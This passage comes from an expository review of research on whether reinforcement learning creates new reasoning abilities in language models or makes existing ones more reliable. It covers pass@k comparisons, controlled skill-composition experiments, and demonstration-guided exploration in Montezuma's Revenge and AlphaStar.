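Suppose a model sets up coordinates for a geometry problem and gets it wrong. Training makes that answer less likely, along with other answers that begin with coordinates, including correct ones to other problems. The model could recover by solving one of those other problems and getting a reward. But if it solves that problem 2% of the time and writes eight answers, there is only a 15% chance that any of them is right. The model gets rewards on easy problems nearly every time it trains on them, so the approaches that suit those problems spread to others. Nguyen and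 colleagues call this a winner-take-all effect.

The experiments used two Qwen models and a Llama model with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. As training went on, the models assigned steadily less probability to correct answers that the base model had written to other problems. Average pass@256 on four benchmarks fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. The more these probabilities fell between two points in training, the more pass@128 fell. This is a correlation, but it fits the mechanism, and choosing different training problems reduced the damage.

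The loss also appears as less varied answers. Wu and colleagues drew 32 answers to each question and measured their entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree. From the base model to DAPO-32B, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.3%, while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.61 to 0.61, roughly the difference between five equally common answers and two. DAPO-32B's choice of individual tokens became more random, so a model can vary its wording more while converging on fewer answers.

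Convergence helps when the answer is right, but when it is wrong, extra attempts mostly repeat the mistake. Raising the temperature only partly fixes this. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as random as its base model's, it improved slightly at large k but still trailed the base model. A small KL penalty, which might be expected to preserve variety, left first-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

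### Longer training

In 2025, a group at NVIDIA replied to the sceptics with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They suspected that earlier runs had been too short and too focused on mathematics for exploration to have much effect. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from R1, for thousands of steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles. To keep it exploring, they periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero. They reported that the trained model solved puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it was given.

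Wu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ProRL, then compared these and other models with their starting points, question by question. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and up to 2,048 in the other subjects counted here.

| Trained model | Parameters | Solved before and after RL | Solved only after | Solved only before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 1.5 billion | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
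| ProRL, version 2 | 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance, because a question that a model solves once in several thousand attempts may well go unsolved the next time. Testing the same model twice would also produce gains and losses, but in about equal numbers. So chance could account for many of ProRL's 48 new questions, but not for its much larger number of losses.

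The puzzles are the best case for ProRL, but the results were mixed. On a hard set of graph-colouring problems, ProRL solved 96% at the first attempt and the starting model solved 12%, yet both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a task of counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30%, compared with 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, including colouring a graph with 20 vertices, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tried.

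Part of ProRL's original advantage arose because it had trained on puzzles from the same collection and learned the answer format the checker required. The starting model might write a palindrome correctly but with spaces between the letters, and the checker would reject it. Wu and colleagues rewrote the instructions and made the checker more tolerant before scoring the answers, so their remaining gains are harder to dismiss. They suggest that the starting model could already do the individual steps of these puzzles but rarely got all of them right together.

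### More samples per problem

ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. The same researchers argued that the cause was too little exploration at each step, and tested this in *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) by raising the number of answers per problem from 16 to 512. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 16 answers includes a correct one 1.6% of the time, and a set of 512 does so 40% of the time.

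They also give a second reason, which concerns correct answers that the model doesn't happen to sample. They simplify the problem to a single token and a single training step, and show that the total probability of the correct tokens changes by

ΔQ = (η/N)·[(R₊ − S)·(1 − Q)·A + (S − R₋)·Q·B + S·(Q·U₋ − (1 − Q)·U₊)].

Q is the total probability of the correct tokens, N is the number of samples, and R₊ and R₋ are the rewards for correct and wrong tokens. S is the sum of the sampled tokens' rewards, each weighted by the token's probability. A and B are the sums of the squared probabilities of the sampled correct and wrong tokens, and U₊ and U₋ are the same sums for the unsampled tokens.

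The first two terms are never negative, so sampled tokens always help. The third can be positive or negative. When S is positive, training lowers the probability of every token the model did not sample, including correct ones. The third term shrinks as N grows, because fewer tokens go unsampled. A token with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 but from 0.6% of groups of 512. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens among 128,000, some correct tokens lost probability when N was small, and none did when N was very large.

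Liu and colleagues then continued training the stalled ProRL model both ways. The last row of the table comes from NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, which reports a longer run.

| Training after step 3,000 | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 samples, 535 steps | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
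| 512 samples, 134 steps | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 samples, 419 steps | 394 | 63.7 | 56.6 | 63.4 |

The plateau was therefore not a fixed limit, at least for average accuracy, but the gains are small. After about 140 hours of training each, the two methods differed by a third of a percentage point over more than 10,000 problem instances, and on a few benchmarks neither improved consistently. These scores also measure reliability. A model can raise all of them without solving any problem that its starting model could not solve in 1,000 attempts, so they don't directly address Yue and colleagues' argument.

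### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts a correct final answer however the model arrived at it, so luck matters more as k grows. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce the answer to a given problem at least once in 1,024 tries 64% of the time, and in 8,192 tries almost always. Language models don't guess evenly, but a base model whose wrong answers are scattered will get more problems right by chance than a trained model that keeps repeating one wrong answer. Some of the problems that RL appears to lose may therefore be ones the base model solved only by chance.

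Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore count an attempt only if the answer and the reasoning are right. They used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. DAPO-32B beat its base model on this measure at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had compared the same two models on AIME 2024 and found that the base model overtook DAPO-32B. If the judge is right, many of the base model's extra correct answers came from faulty reasoning.

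Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that RL favours sound reasoning even though it rewards only answers. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts reason soundly, and that sound attempts give the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 20%. The average reward is 0.41 and its standard deviation 0.49. Sound attempts then have an average advantage of (0.90 − 0.41)/0.49, or +1.0, and unsound ones −0.43, so training shifts probability towards the sound ones. The proof assumes large groups of attempts and a model whose sound attempts succeed more often than its unsound ones. It also assumes that some attempts are already sound, so it explains how sound reasoning becomes common but not how it first appears. In Yu and colleagues' puzzle experiments, accuracy often rose while the written reasoning became less complete, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the proof.

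The result depends heavily on the judge. Wu and colleagues found that DAPO-32B's answers are on average more than three times as long as its base model's, so a judge that marks brief but valid solutions as incomplete would favour the trained model at every k.

Yue and colleagues also checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions. Among the GSM8K problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could occasionally get right without any working, which left 18. Of the hardest that remained, the base model had a valid solution for 5 of 6, setting aside one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The programming results are better evidence than these small samples. The curves crossed there too, and a program is very unlikely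 to pass a full set of tests by luck. Luck probably explains some, but not all, of the base models' advantage in mathematics.

### Whether one success in a thousand is an ability

Li and Liu decided not to require that a new ability be strictly impossible for the base model, because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability. For the same reason, the claim that "the base model can already do it" is meaningful only with a stated number of attempts. Wu and colleagues therefore define a model's reach by a minimum success rate.

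The number of attempts also limits the opposite claim. If a model fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 8,192 failures the limit is about 0.04%, so a problem that a base model seems never to solve may be one that it solves once in 10,000 attempts.

Which threshold makes sense depends on whether correct answers can be identified. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a model 1,000 times and keep the one program that passes, so the base model has the ability for that programmer, though using it takes a lot of compute. A student who asks for help with an integral sees one answer and can't tell whether it is correct. A model that is right once in a thousand times doesn't have the ability in any useful sense for that student, and RL supplies it.

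Reliability on short tasks can also make longer ones feasible. Suppose a job consists of ten independent steps, each as hard as the graph-colouring problems above. At 12% per step, the starting model would finish the job about once in 1.6 billion attempts. At 96% per step, the trained model would finish it about two times in three. The trained model would seem to have a new ability when tested on the whole job, even though a test on single steps, with 2,048 attempts for each, would show no difference between the two models. This makes sharpening and discovery harder to separate than the dispute suggests, and it is one reason to study combinations directly. In the controlled experiments of *Select and Improve* (2026), for example, RL improved a model's choice between strategies that SFT had already taught it.

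### Small models and larger ones

Most of this evidence comes from small models. ProRL and BroRL used models with 1.5 billion parameters, Du and colleagues used about the same size, and Nguyen and colleagues used at most 7 billion. Wu and colleagues' question-by-question counts stop at 14 billion, while Yue and colleagues' detailed results and those of Wen and colleagues go up to 32 billion. R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters.

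The runs were also short. Yue and colleagues' own training lasted 450 steps, and only 220 steps when they tested using 32 samples per problem instead of 8. The extra samples raised pass@128 slightly, but the base model still scored higher. ProRL's run of 3,000 steps is long by academic standards, but R1-Zero trained for more than 10,000.

In Wu and colleagues' counts, the 14-billion-parameter models lost far fewer questions than the 1.5-billion-parameter ones, and also gained fewer. Larger models may retain more of their existing abilities, but it is equally possible that the questions were too easy for them, since a model that already solves nearly all the questions can gain few new ones.

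There is little evidence for stronger models. In their slides, Yue and colleagues list tests at 72 billion parameters and report the same pattern in a preliminary experiment with Magistral Medium, a reasoning model that the French company Mistral trained purely with RL. Yue and colleagues describe it as near the frontier in mid-2025. Outside researchers can repeat the test only with access to both the trained model and its base model, and developers of the most capable systems seldom release the base model.

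## Controlled tasks: what the model must already know

Nobody outside the developers can list everything in the pre-training data of a model such as Qwen. When the model solves a new competition problem after reinforcement learning (RL), the method could have come from a web page or from the model's own attempts during RL. Several researchers have therefore invented tasks that no web page covers. They train a model on chosen skills with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), apply RL on problems that require more than those skills, and measure the gain. Because they wrote or selected the demonstrations, they know which skills the model was trained on before RL and which combinations were missing.

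RL depended heavily on earlier training in all of these experiments, but the results conflict on whether RL can teach a model to combine two skills it has only used separately.

### One problem solved in two directions

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman use arithmetic on the numbers from 0 to 10, where counting past 10 returns to 0, so 7 + 6 = 2. Each problem renames the numbers at random (6 might become "e3"), which makes remembered sums less useful. An evaluation problem gives a starting number and a list of operations and asks for the result. An inversion problem gives the result instead and asks for the starting number.

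In a short inversion problem without the renaming, adding 3 to an unknown number x and then multiplying by 5 gives 1, and the task is to find x. Dividing by 5 in this system is the same as multiplying by 9, because 5 × 9 = 45, which is one more than a multiple of 11.

- Backward reasoning starts from the result. Undoing the multiplication gives 1 × 9 = 9, and undoing the addition gives 9 − 3 = 6.
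- Forward reasoning starts from x. Adding 3 and multiplying by 5 gives 5x + 15, which is 5x + 4. If 5x + 4 = 1, then 5x = −3, which is 8, so x = 8 × 9 = 72, which is 6.

Both methods are correct, but backward reasoning works with one number at a time, while forward reasoning keeps track of an expression and has to solve an equation at the end. On evaluation problems, forward reasoning is easier.

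Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,048 worked solutions to problems of two to five steps. One copy was trained only on forward reasoning, one only on backward reasoning, and one on a random mixture. All three then solved about 80% of new problems of the same length. The single-strategy models solved almost all the problems that suited their strategy and roughly 55–65% of the others. The mixed model used a strategy at random, often the wrong one.

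The researchers then trained each copy with RL on problems of six to nine steps, rewarding only correct final answers. For comparison, they ran RL on problems as short as the demonstrations. The table shows accuracy on the longer problems.

| Training | Backward only | Forward only | Both strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.5% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| SFT, then RL on 2–5 steps | 18.4% | 48.0% | 60.0% |
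| SFT, then RL on 6–9 steps | 50.8% | 58.3% | 95.7% |

The mixed model started behind the forward-only model and finished far ahead. Within about 40 training steps, it learned to reason forward on evaluation problems and backward on inversion problems, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call strategy selection. A slower process, strategy improvement, made the model more accurate at carrying out the strategy it chose. The backward-only model had only one strategy, so its results show strategy improvement alone. RL raised its accuracy on inversion problems from 39% to 96%, but its accuracy on evaluation problems stayed at about 12%.

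The single-strategy models allow a rough estimate of what each process contributes. A model that always chose the right strategy, but carried it out no better than before RL, would score about 97% on evaluation problems and 39% on inversion problems, or 68% overall. One that chose at random but had improved at both strategies would score about 55%. A model with both changes would score 98%, close to the mixed model's actual result. Better selection alone therefore raises the score more than better execution alone, as the paper concludes, but most of the improvement in backward reasoning raises the score only when the model also chooses that strategy for the right problems.

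Improvement also required training on harder problems than those in the demonstrations. RL on problems of two to five steps helped the mixed model choose between strategies, but it made both single-strategy models slightly worse on longer problems.

By one standard, the mixed model exceeded its demonstrations, because it learned to solve nine-step problems, and fifteen-step problems in another run, after seeing worked solutions of at most five steps. But no new strategy appeared. The best evidence comes from the single-strategy models, since a new strategy would have greatly increased their reward. The forward-only model kept failing almost 90% of the longer inversion problems and did not learn backward reasoning during RL, although backward reasoning would have solved them.

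Selection may also explain why some habits spread during RL. When 90% of the RL problems were evaluation problems, about 90% of the mixed model's solutions came to use forward reasoning. The model had matched its strategy to the problems, but a researcher who only counted strategies would think one was taking over. The same effect could partly explain the rise of "wait" in R1-Zero's answers.

### Learning to nest functions

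Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Suppose func_15 doubles the last letter and func_16 reverses the string. Then func_15("cat") is "catt", and func_16(func_15("cat")) is "ttac".

In the first stage of training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model received the definition of a function and worked out its output for various strings. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the resulting examples, so it had to memorise what each function name meant. In the second stage, they trained the model on problems using some of the functions and tested it on combinations of the others. The model had learned these other functions individually in the first stage but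 had not practised combining them.

| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| SFT on correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% | – |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | About 30% | About 15% |

RL on pairs of functions therefore taught the model a skill that it could apply to other functions and deeper nesting. After this training, 55% of its remaining errors came from getting a single function wrong, and it ignored or misread the nesting much less often. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills but had never practised combining them solved 35% of the harder problems after RL on strings.

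The poor result for SFT is surprising, since training a model on its own correct answers is close to RL. The model trained on fictional facts also showed that SFT can teach some combining. One remaining difference between SFT and RL is that RL penalises wrong answers and keeps sampling new answers during training. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a 2026 workshop paper, made a similar comparison on another task. It found that SFT on selected answers produced many shortcuts, often invalid ones, while RL concentrated on valid steps the model could reuse.

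### Why the results on combining conflict

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested combination by chaining problems, so that the answer to one part became a number in the next. They prepared two SFT datasets. Both contained ordinary problems of two to five steps, and one also contained two-part problems with a single step in each part. They then ran RL on problems with three to five parts.

RL brought large gains on the longer chains with the two-part examples but none without them, even though the model could do every part separately. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this is in tension with the string experiment, and concludes that RL can extend a model's ability to combine parts but does not teach it from scratch.

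The experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain the conflict. The most important is probably how hard the first RL problems were. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs of functions, and they report that accuracy on three-function problems rose from about 5% to 30%. The model therefore sometimes combined functions correctly from the start, which gave RL successes to reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from single problems to chains of three to five.

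Suppose a model solves 20% of two-part problems, and each further part cuts its success rate to a fifth of what it was. If it samples eight answers to a two-part problem, at least one will be correct 83% of the time. On four-part problems its success rate is 0.8%, and only 6% of groups of eight will include a correct answer. The same algorithm could then teach the model to combine skills in an experiment that uses two-part problems and fail to do so in one that uses four-part problems.

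Pre-training could also have supplied the missing examples. A Llama model is trained on a great deal of code, which is full of expressions like f(g(x)). Hiding the functions' definitions withholds what they do, but the model has already learned what the brackets mean. A chain of problems about renamed numbers has no such familiar notation, and the Qwen model was much smaller.

The third difference is the SFT. The Llama model learned from its own reasoning, while the Qwen model was trained for 20 passes on solutions in a fixed format, which may have made it less flexible.

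To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could take the Qwen model that had seen no two-part examples and start RL with two-part problems instead of longer ones. *Select and Improve* does not report this experiment.

Other studies also disagree about how much RL contributes to a model's ability to combine operations. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) had models with 4 to 32 billion parameters write short programs from basic operations. They conclude that the ability to combine operations comes from SFT, and that RL maintains it without extending it to longer combinations. A handful of examples that allowed no shortcut was enough, while ten times as many examples with a shortcut had no effect. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* attributes more of the ability to RL, but also finds that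 exposure to the basic operations is insufficient unless pre-training has organised them into procedures.

### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied a more practical combination, using memorised facts together with facts in a prompt. They wrote short biographies of thousands of invented people. A prompt might name a magazine's new editor and ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner, when the model has memorised who the partner is and what the partner does.

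One experiment compared two ways of preparing a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for RL on questions that combine memorised facts with facts in the prompt. The first used SFT on separate questions about each kind of fact. The second used SFT on the combined questions from the start. The tests covered sequences of relations seen in training, new sequences of familiar relations, and sequences with a relation absent from every training question.

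| Training | Familiar sequences | New sequences | Unpractised relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on separate skills | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| SFT on separate skills, then RL | 82% | 67% | 51% |
| SFT on combined questions | 72% | 60% | 26% |
| SFT on combined questions, then RL | 79% | 67% | 33% |

The advantage on unpractised relations held across three training runs and when both recipes used equal amounts of SFT data. A model taught only one of the two skills generalised poorly after the same RL.

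Cheng and colleagues also compared pass@k before and after RL. The RL model stayed well ahead even at 512 attempts when SFT had covered the separate skills, but the model without RL caught up at about 32 attempts when SFT had covered combined questions. The lasting lead in the separate-skills case is the opposite of what usually happened on natural benchmarks, and they take it as evidence that RL created a new ability. Before RL, 86% of the errors they examined in the separate-skills model involved facts in the prompt, usually early in the chain. After RL, 70% involved memorised facts and came much later.

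However, the separate skills were less basic than their name suggests, because each question, whether about memorised facts or facts in the prompt, already required chaining two to five facts. So the model had practised chaining before RL and only had to learn to switch between sources. This fits the requirement in *Select and Improve* that some combination be present beforehand.

RL accounts for only part of the benefit. SFT on all three kinds of question at once, with no RL, reached 43% on unpractised relations, compared with 51% for separate-skills SFT followed by RL in the same set of tests. Much of the benefit therefore came from including the separate skills. RL can still help substantially after combined SFT. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised accuracy on familiar sequences from 51% to 84%. On unpractised relations, however, that model reached only 17%, compared with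 37% when RL followed separate-skills SFT.

### Practising the parts or the whole

In the string experiment, RL on single functions hardly helped with pairs of them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same for mathematics. RL often raised accuracy on individual skills above 69%, but in almost all cases models that had mastered two skills could not solve problems that needed both.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this systematically in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using data structures, or ways of organising information in a computer. They used RL to train one copy of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and a second copy on sequences of operations, each applied to the list the previous one produced. Both copies were trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested on problems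 of length up to 30.

RL on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations. RL on single operations improved those operations but helped little with sequences, especially when insertions and deletions alternated. The gap was largest on tasks where several lines of calculation separate and later rejoin. On these tasks, both copies of the model were nearly perfect at single operations, but the copy trained only on single operations soon fell to almost zero on whole tasks. Two other models showed the same asymmetry when sequences mixed insertions and deletions, as did a small test on calling software tools, where the tasks needed either one call or several.

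Part of the explanation is that errors add up, but He and colleagues also point to situations that rarely arise in single-step practice. They prove that

P(failure on a whole task) ≤ C·ε.

Here ε is the model's error rate in single-step practice. Each situation has a ratio, which is the number of times it is expected to occur in a correctly solved task divided by its share of single-step practice. C is the largest of these ratios. For a task of T steps, C is at least T.

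Suppose a tree of numbers has an awkward shape in 0.1% of practice examples, but in 5% of the steps of a 20-step task. A model that always fails on this shape, and only on this shape, gets 99.9% of the practice examples right. If the awkward steps occur independently, it fails 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of the whole tasks. Practice on whole tasks would expose the weakness. Transfer from whole tasks to single steps is easier to guarantee, because if a mistake at the first step ruins a task, the model can't make first-step mistakes more often than it fails tasks.

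The copy trained with RL on sequences had more practice, because each problem included more operations. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the other copy was already nearly perfect at single operations on the hardest type of task. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, a 2026 paper that uses string functions like those of Yuan and colleagues, also found that RL on combinations taught single functions as well as direct training on them did.

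The approach also works with ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the model needed the first answer to solve the second. After RL on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

However, the average score on problems of a given length can hide differences in how well a model handles each expression structure. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models learned Countdown by RL alone and generalised to more numbers and to unseen shapes of expression. They mastered balanced expressions such as (7 − 2) × (9 − 5) before deeper ones, and remained unreliable on expressions where each calculation sits inside the right-hand side of another, such as 7 −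 (2 × (9 − 5)).

### Controlling pre-training as well

All the models described so far had read ordinary text and code before the experiments began, so it was unclear what they already knew. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models from scratch. Each had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of invented word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses did not inflate pass@k.

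Copies of the model were trained with RL on problems from different ranges of difficulty. On problems like those in pre-training, RL raised first-attempt accuracy but never pass@128. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 points. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were too easy or too hard.

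Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two sides of the pass@k dispute. Standard mathematics and programming benchmarks resemble pre-training data, so RL mostly makes existing abilities reliable, while on less familiar problems it can add new ones. This is plausible, but experiments on small models can't confirm what larger models' pre-training data contained.

A second experiment varied the models' prior exposure to a setting. Problems about animals in a zoo and teachers in a school, for example, can require the same calculations with different words. The researchers pre-trained models on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but included only two-operation problems from another. Half of the later RL problems came from the second setting. When that setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pre-training data, RL failed to transfer the model's skills to it. With 1%, transfer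 worked even for problems of 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The exposure needed was a small share of the pre-training data, but it still amounted to about 100 million of the 10 billion tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how to divide a fixed amount of computation between RL and mid-training, which is further next-token training on examples close to the RL problems. Using 20% for RL gave the best first-attempt accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On problems with 15 to 20, a larger share for RL worked better, and combining mid-training with RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points. Worked solutions and exploration therefore complemented each other, and exploration mattered more on problems further from the examples.

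### Conditions for a gain

The table compares what models had practised before RL with what RL then required.

| Experiment | Combining practised before RL | RL problems | Gain on harder or new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None across parts | 3–5 parts | None |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | 2 parts | 3–5 parts | Large |
| Yuan and colleagues | None in the first stage | Single functions | Almost none |
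| Yuan and colleagues | None in the first stage | 2 functions | From 5% to about 30% on 3 functions |
| Cheng and colleagues | Chains within each source | Chains across sources | From 22% to 51% on unpractised relations |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2–10 operations | 11–14 operations | Up to 42 points in pass@128 |

Together, the experiments support three conditions: the model must already know the individual skills, the RL problems must require combining them, and the model must occasionally succeed at those problems. The individual skills can be weak at first, because RL on combinations can also strengthen them, but it cannot easily supply missing skills. When He and colleagues tested their models on tasks that needed unfamiliar skills, such as working in several dimensions, RL on combinations helped only modestly.

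Researchers still disagree about whether demonstrations must include examples of combining skills. Yuan and colleagues' result suggests that they need not, provided the model can already occasionally combine two skills, for whatever reason. Their model started at 5% accuracy on problems combining three functions, so it is hard to say that RL created the ability from nothing. But accuracy rose to 30% on functions the model had never practised combining, which requires more than recalling stored solutions.

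It is also unclear whether RL is needed. SFT generalised much worse than RL in the string and data-structure experiments, but came fairly close in Cheng and colleagues' experiment when the training data mixed separate and combined questions. Some of the difference may come from narrow demonstrations, as with the card game in which SFT seemed to memorise.

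## Problems the model never solves by chance

In the controlled tasks, reinforcement learning (RL) helped only if the model occasionally solved the problems it practised on. Drawing more samples makes a rare success easier to find, but it doesn't help with a problem the model would solve once in ten billion attempts. For problems like that, researchers have to change how the model makes its attempts, usually by giving it help that they later withdraw.

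### One recording of Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder to reach the first key. None of these moves earns points. An agent that acts at random scores about once in half a million steps. T-REX, which learned from ranked human recordings, failed to beat them in this game.

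In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent with one recording of a human playing the game, working backwards from the end of the recording.

1. The agent starts from a position near the end of the recording.
2. It plays on from there, and an ordinary RL algorithm trains it on the game's score.
3. Once at least 20% of its attempts match or beat the recording's score over the rest of the game, the starting point moves back a little.
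4. This continues until the agent plays from the beginning without the recording.

The recorded demonstration guides exploration by supplying starting positions and a score to match, and the agent gets no reward for copying its moves. Before each attempt, the program replays a few recorded moves to put the network's memory in the right state, but it leaves them out of the training data, so the agent is not trained to imitate them.

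Suppose a game consists of 20 choices between two actions. The wrong action ends the game, and the player scores only by getting all 20 right. Guessing succeeds about once in 2²⁰ games, or once in a million. An agent that starts at the last choice finds the right action in two tries on average. It then starts one choice earlier, where it again has only one choice to learn because it already knows the rest. If one success is enough to learn each choice, learning the whole game takes about 40 tries.

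Salimans and Chen ran this kind of game at different lengths. Training time grew exponentially with length when the agent always started at the beginning, but only with the square of the length when its starting point moved back step by step from the end. It grew with the square because the number of tries is proportional to the length, and each try gets longer as the starting point moves back.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the recorded demonstration. It collected more diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which neither the researchers nor its only demonstrator had known about. Imitation-based methods had reached 41,098 at most, though unlike the agent, they did not need to restart the game from saved positions.

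The recording set a fairly low standard. Salimans and Chen describe themselves as novices, and they reached 71,500 points with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. Expert players have scored more than ten times as much without such a tool. The agent beat the demonstration's score by 4%, which is still far below the best human scores.

The method was also fragile. When the researchers made the game repeat the agent's previous action 25% of the time, its average score fell to 10,000. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so they could not measure how much results varied between runs. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) also reports that some runs failed to converge. The method worked much less well on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall, where the researchers could not find settings that carried the agent all the way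 back to the start.

### Human replays in AlphaStar

A single recording was enough for a game that plays out in much the same way every time. In StarCraft II, two players build armies and fight in real time, so an agent must also respond to whatever its opponent does. It has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won.

In StarCraft II, RL tends to get stuck on one strategy. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. RL then makes the agent less likely to build aircraft, even if a skilled player would win with them. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by using human games throughout the training of their agent, AlphaStar.

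AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%, which alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. It then trained by RL against a changing league of other agents, with a KL penalty that discouraged it from moving away from the policy it had learned from human games. Vinyals and colleagues also drew strategies at random from those games and sometimes rewarded the agent for following them. Each strategy was described partly by the first 20 buildings and units the player made.

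They measured the effect of each use in a simplified version with one map and one match-up, using a rating scale on which a bot that never acts scores zero.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None, RL only | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| Imitation, then RL with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

Without human games, RL in StarCraft produced an agent weaker than the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, which is rated 418. Starting from imitation raised the rating enormously, but RL then added only 84 points, enough for an expected score of about 62% against the imitating policy. The KL penalty added another 380 points. In the summarisation experiments, a KL penalty limited the damage from an inaccurate reward model. In StarCraft the reward is whether the agent won, so the penalty probably helped mainly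 by keeping the agent trying strategies it would otherwise have dropped. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives the same explanation, and puts the chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge at almost zero.

The full version of AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked players, which made it far better than the typical player in its data but not clearly better than the best ones. The last part of its imitation training used 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200, while AlphaStar's ratings with the game's three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835.

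### Starting from part of a solution

Restarting partway through is easier with a language model than with a game, because a half-finished solution can be included in the prompt. When a model can't solve a problem, methods such as BREAD and POPE give it the first part of a reference solution and let it continue from there.

In the earlier example, a solution has ten steps and the model gets each step right one time in ten. Starting from the beginning, it succeeds once in ten billion attempts. If it is given the first nine steps, it succeeds 10% of the time, and a group of 16 attempts includes at least one success 81% of the time. If RL then raises its success on the last step to 90%, the model will finish correctly from the eighth step 9% of the time, and 78% of groups will include a success.

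The starting point has to move back, or at least vary, because a model that always receives the opening never practises writing one. The model also has to apply what it learns to openings that differ from the reference. Salimans and Chen's agent had the same difficulty, since it seldom reached the exact positions in the recording and had to treat similar positions alike.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, argue that this mismatch limits all methods that rely on an expert's solutions, because the model can't fully absorb reasoning unlike its own. They instead give only the correct final answer to a slowly updated copy of the model, which writes reasoning that leads to it. With that reasoning in its prompt, the copy acts as the teacher in on-policy distillation, while the model being trained works on the problem without any hint.

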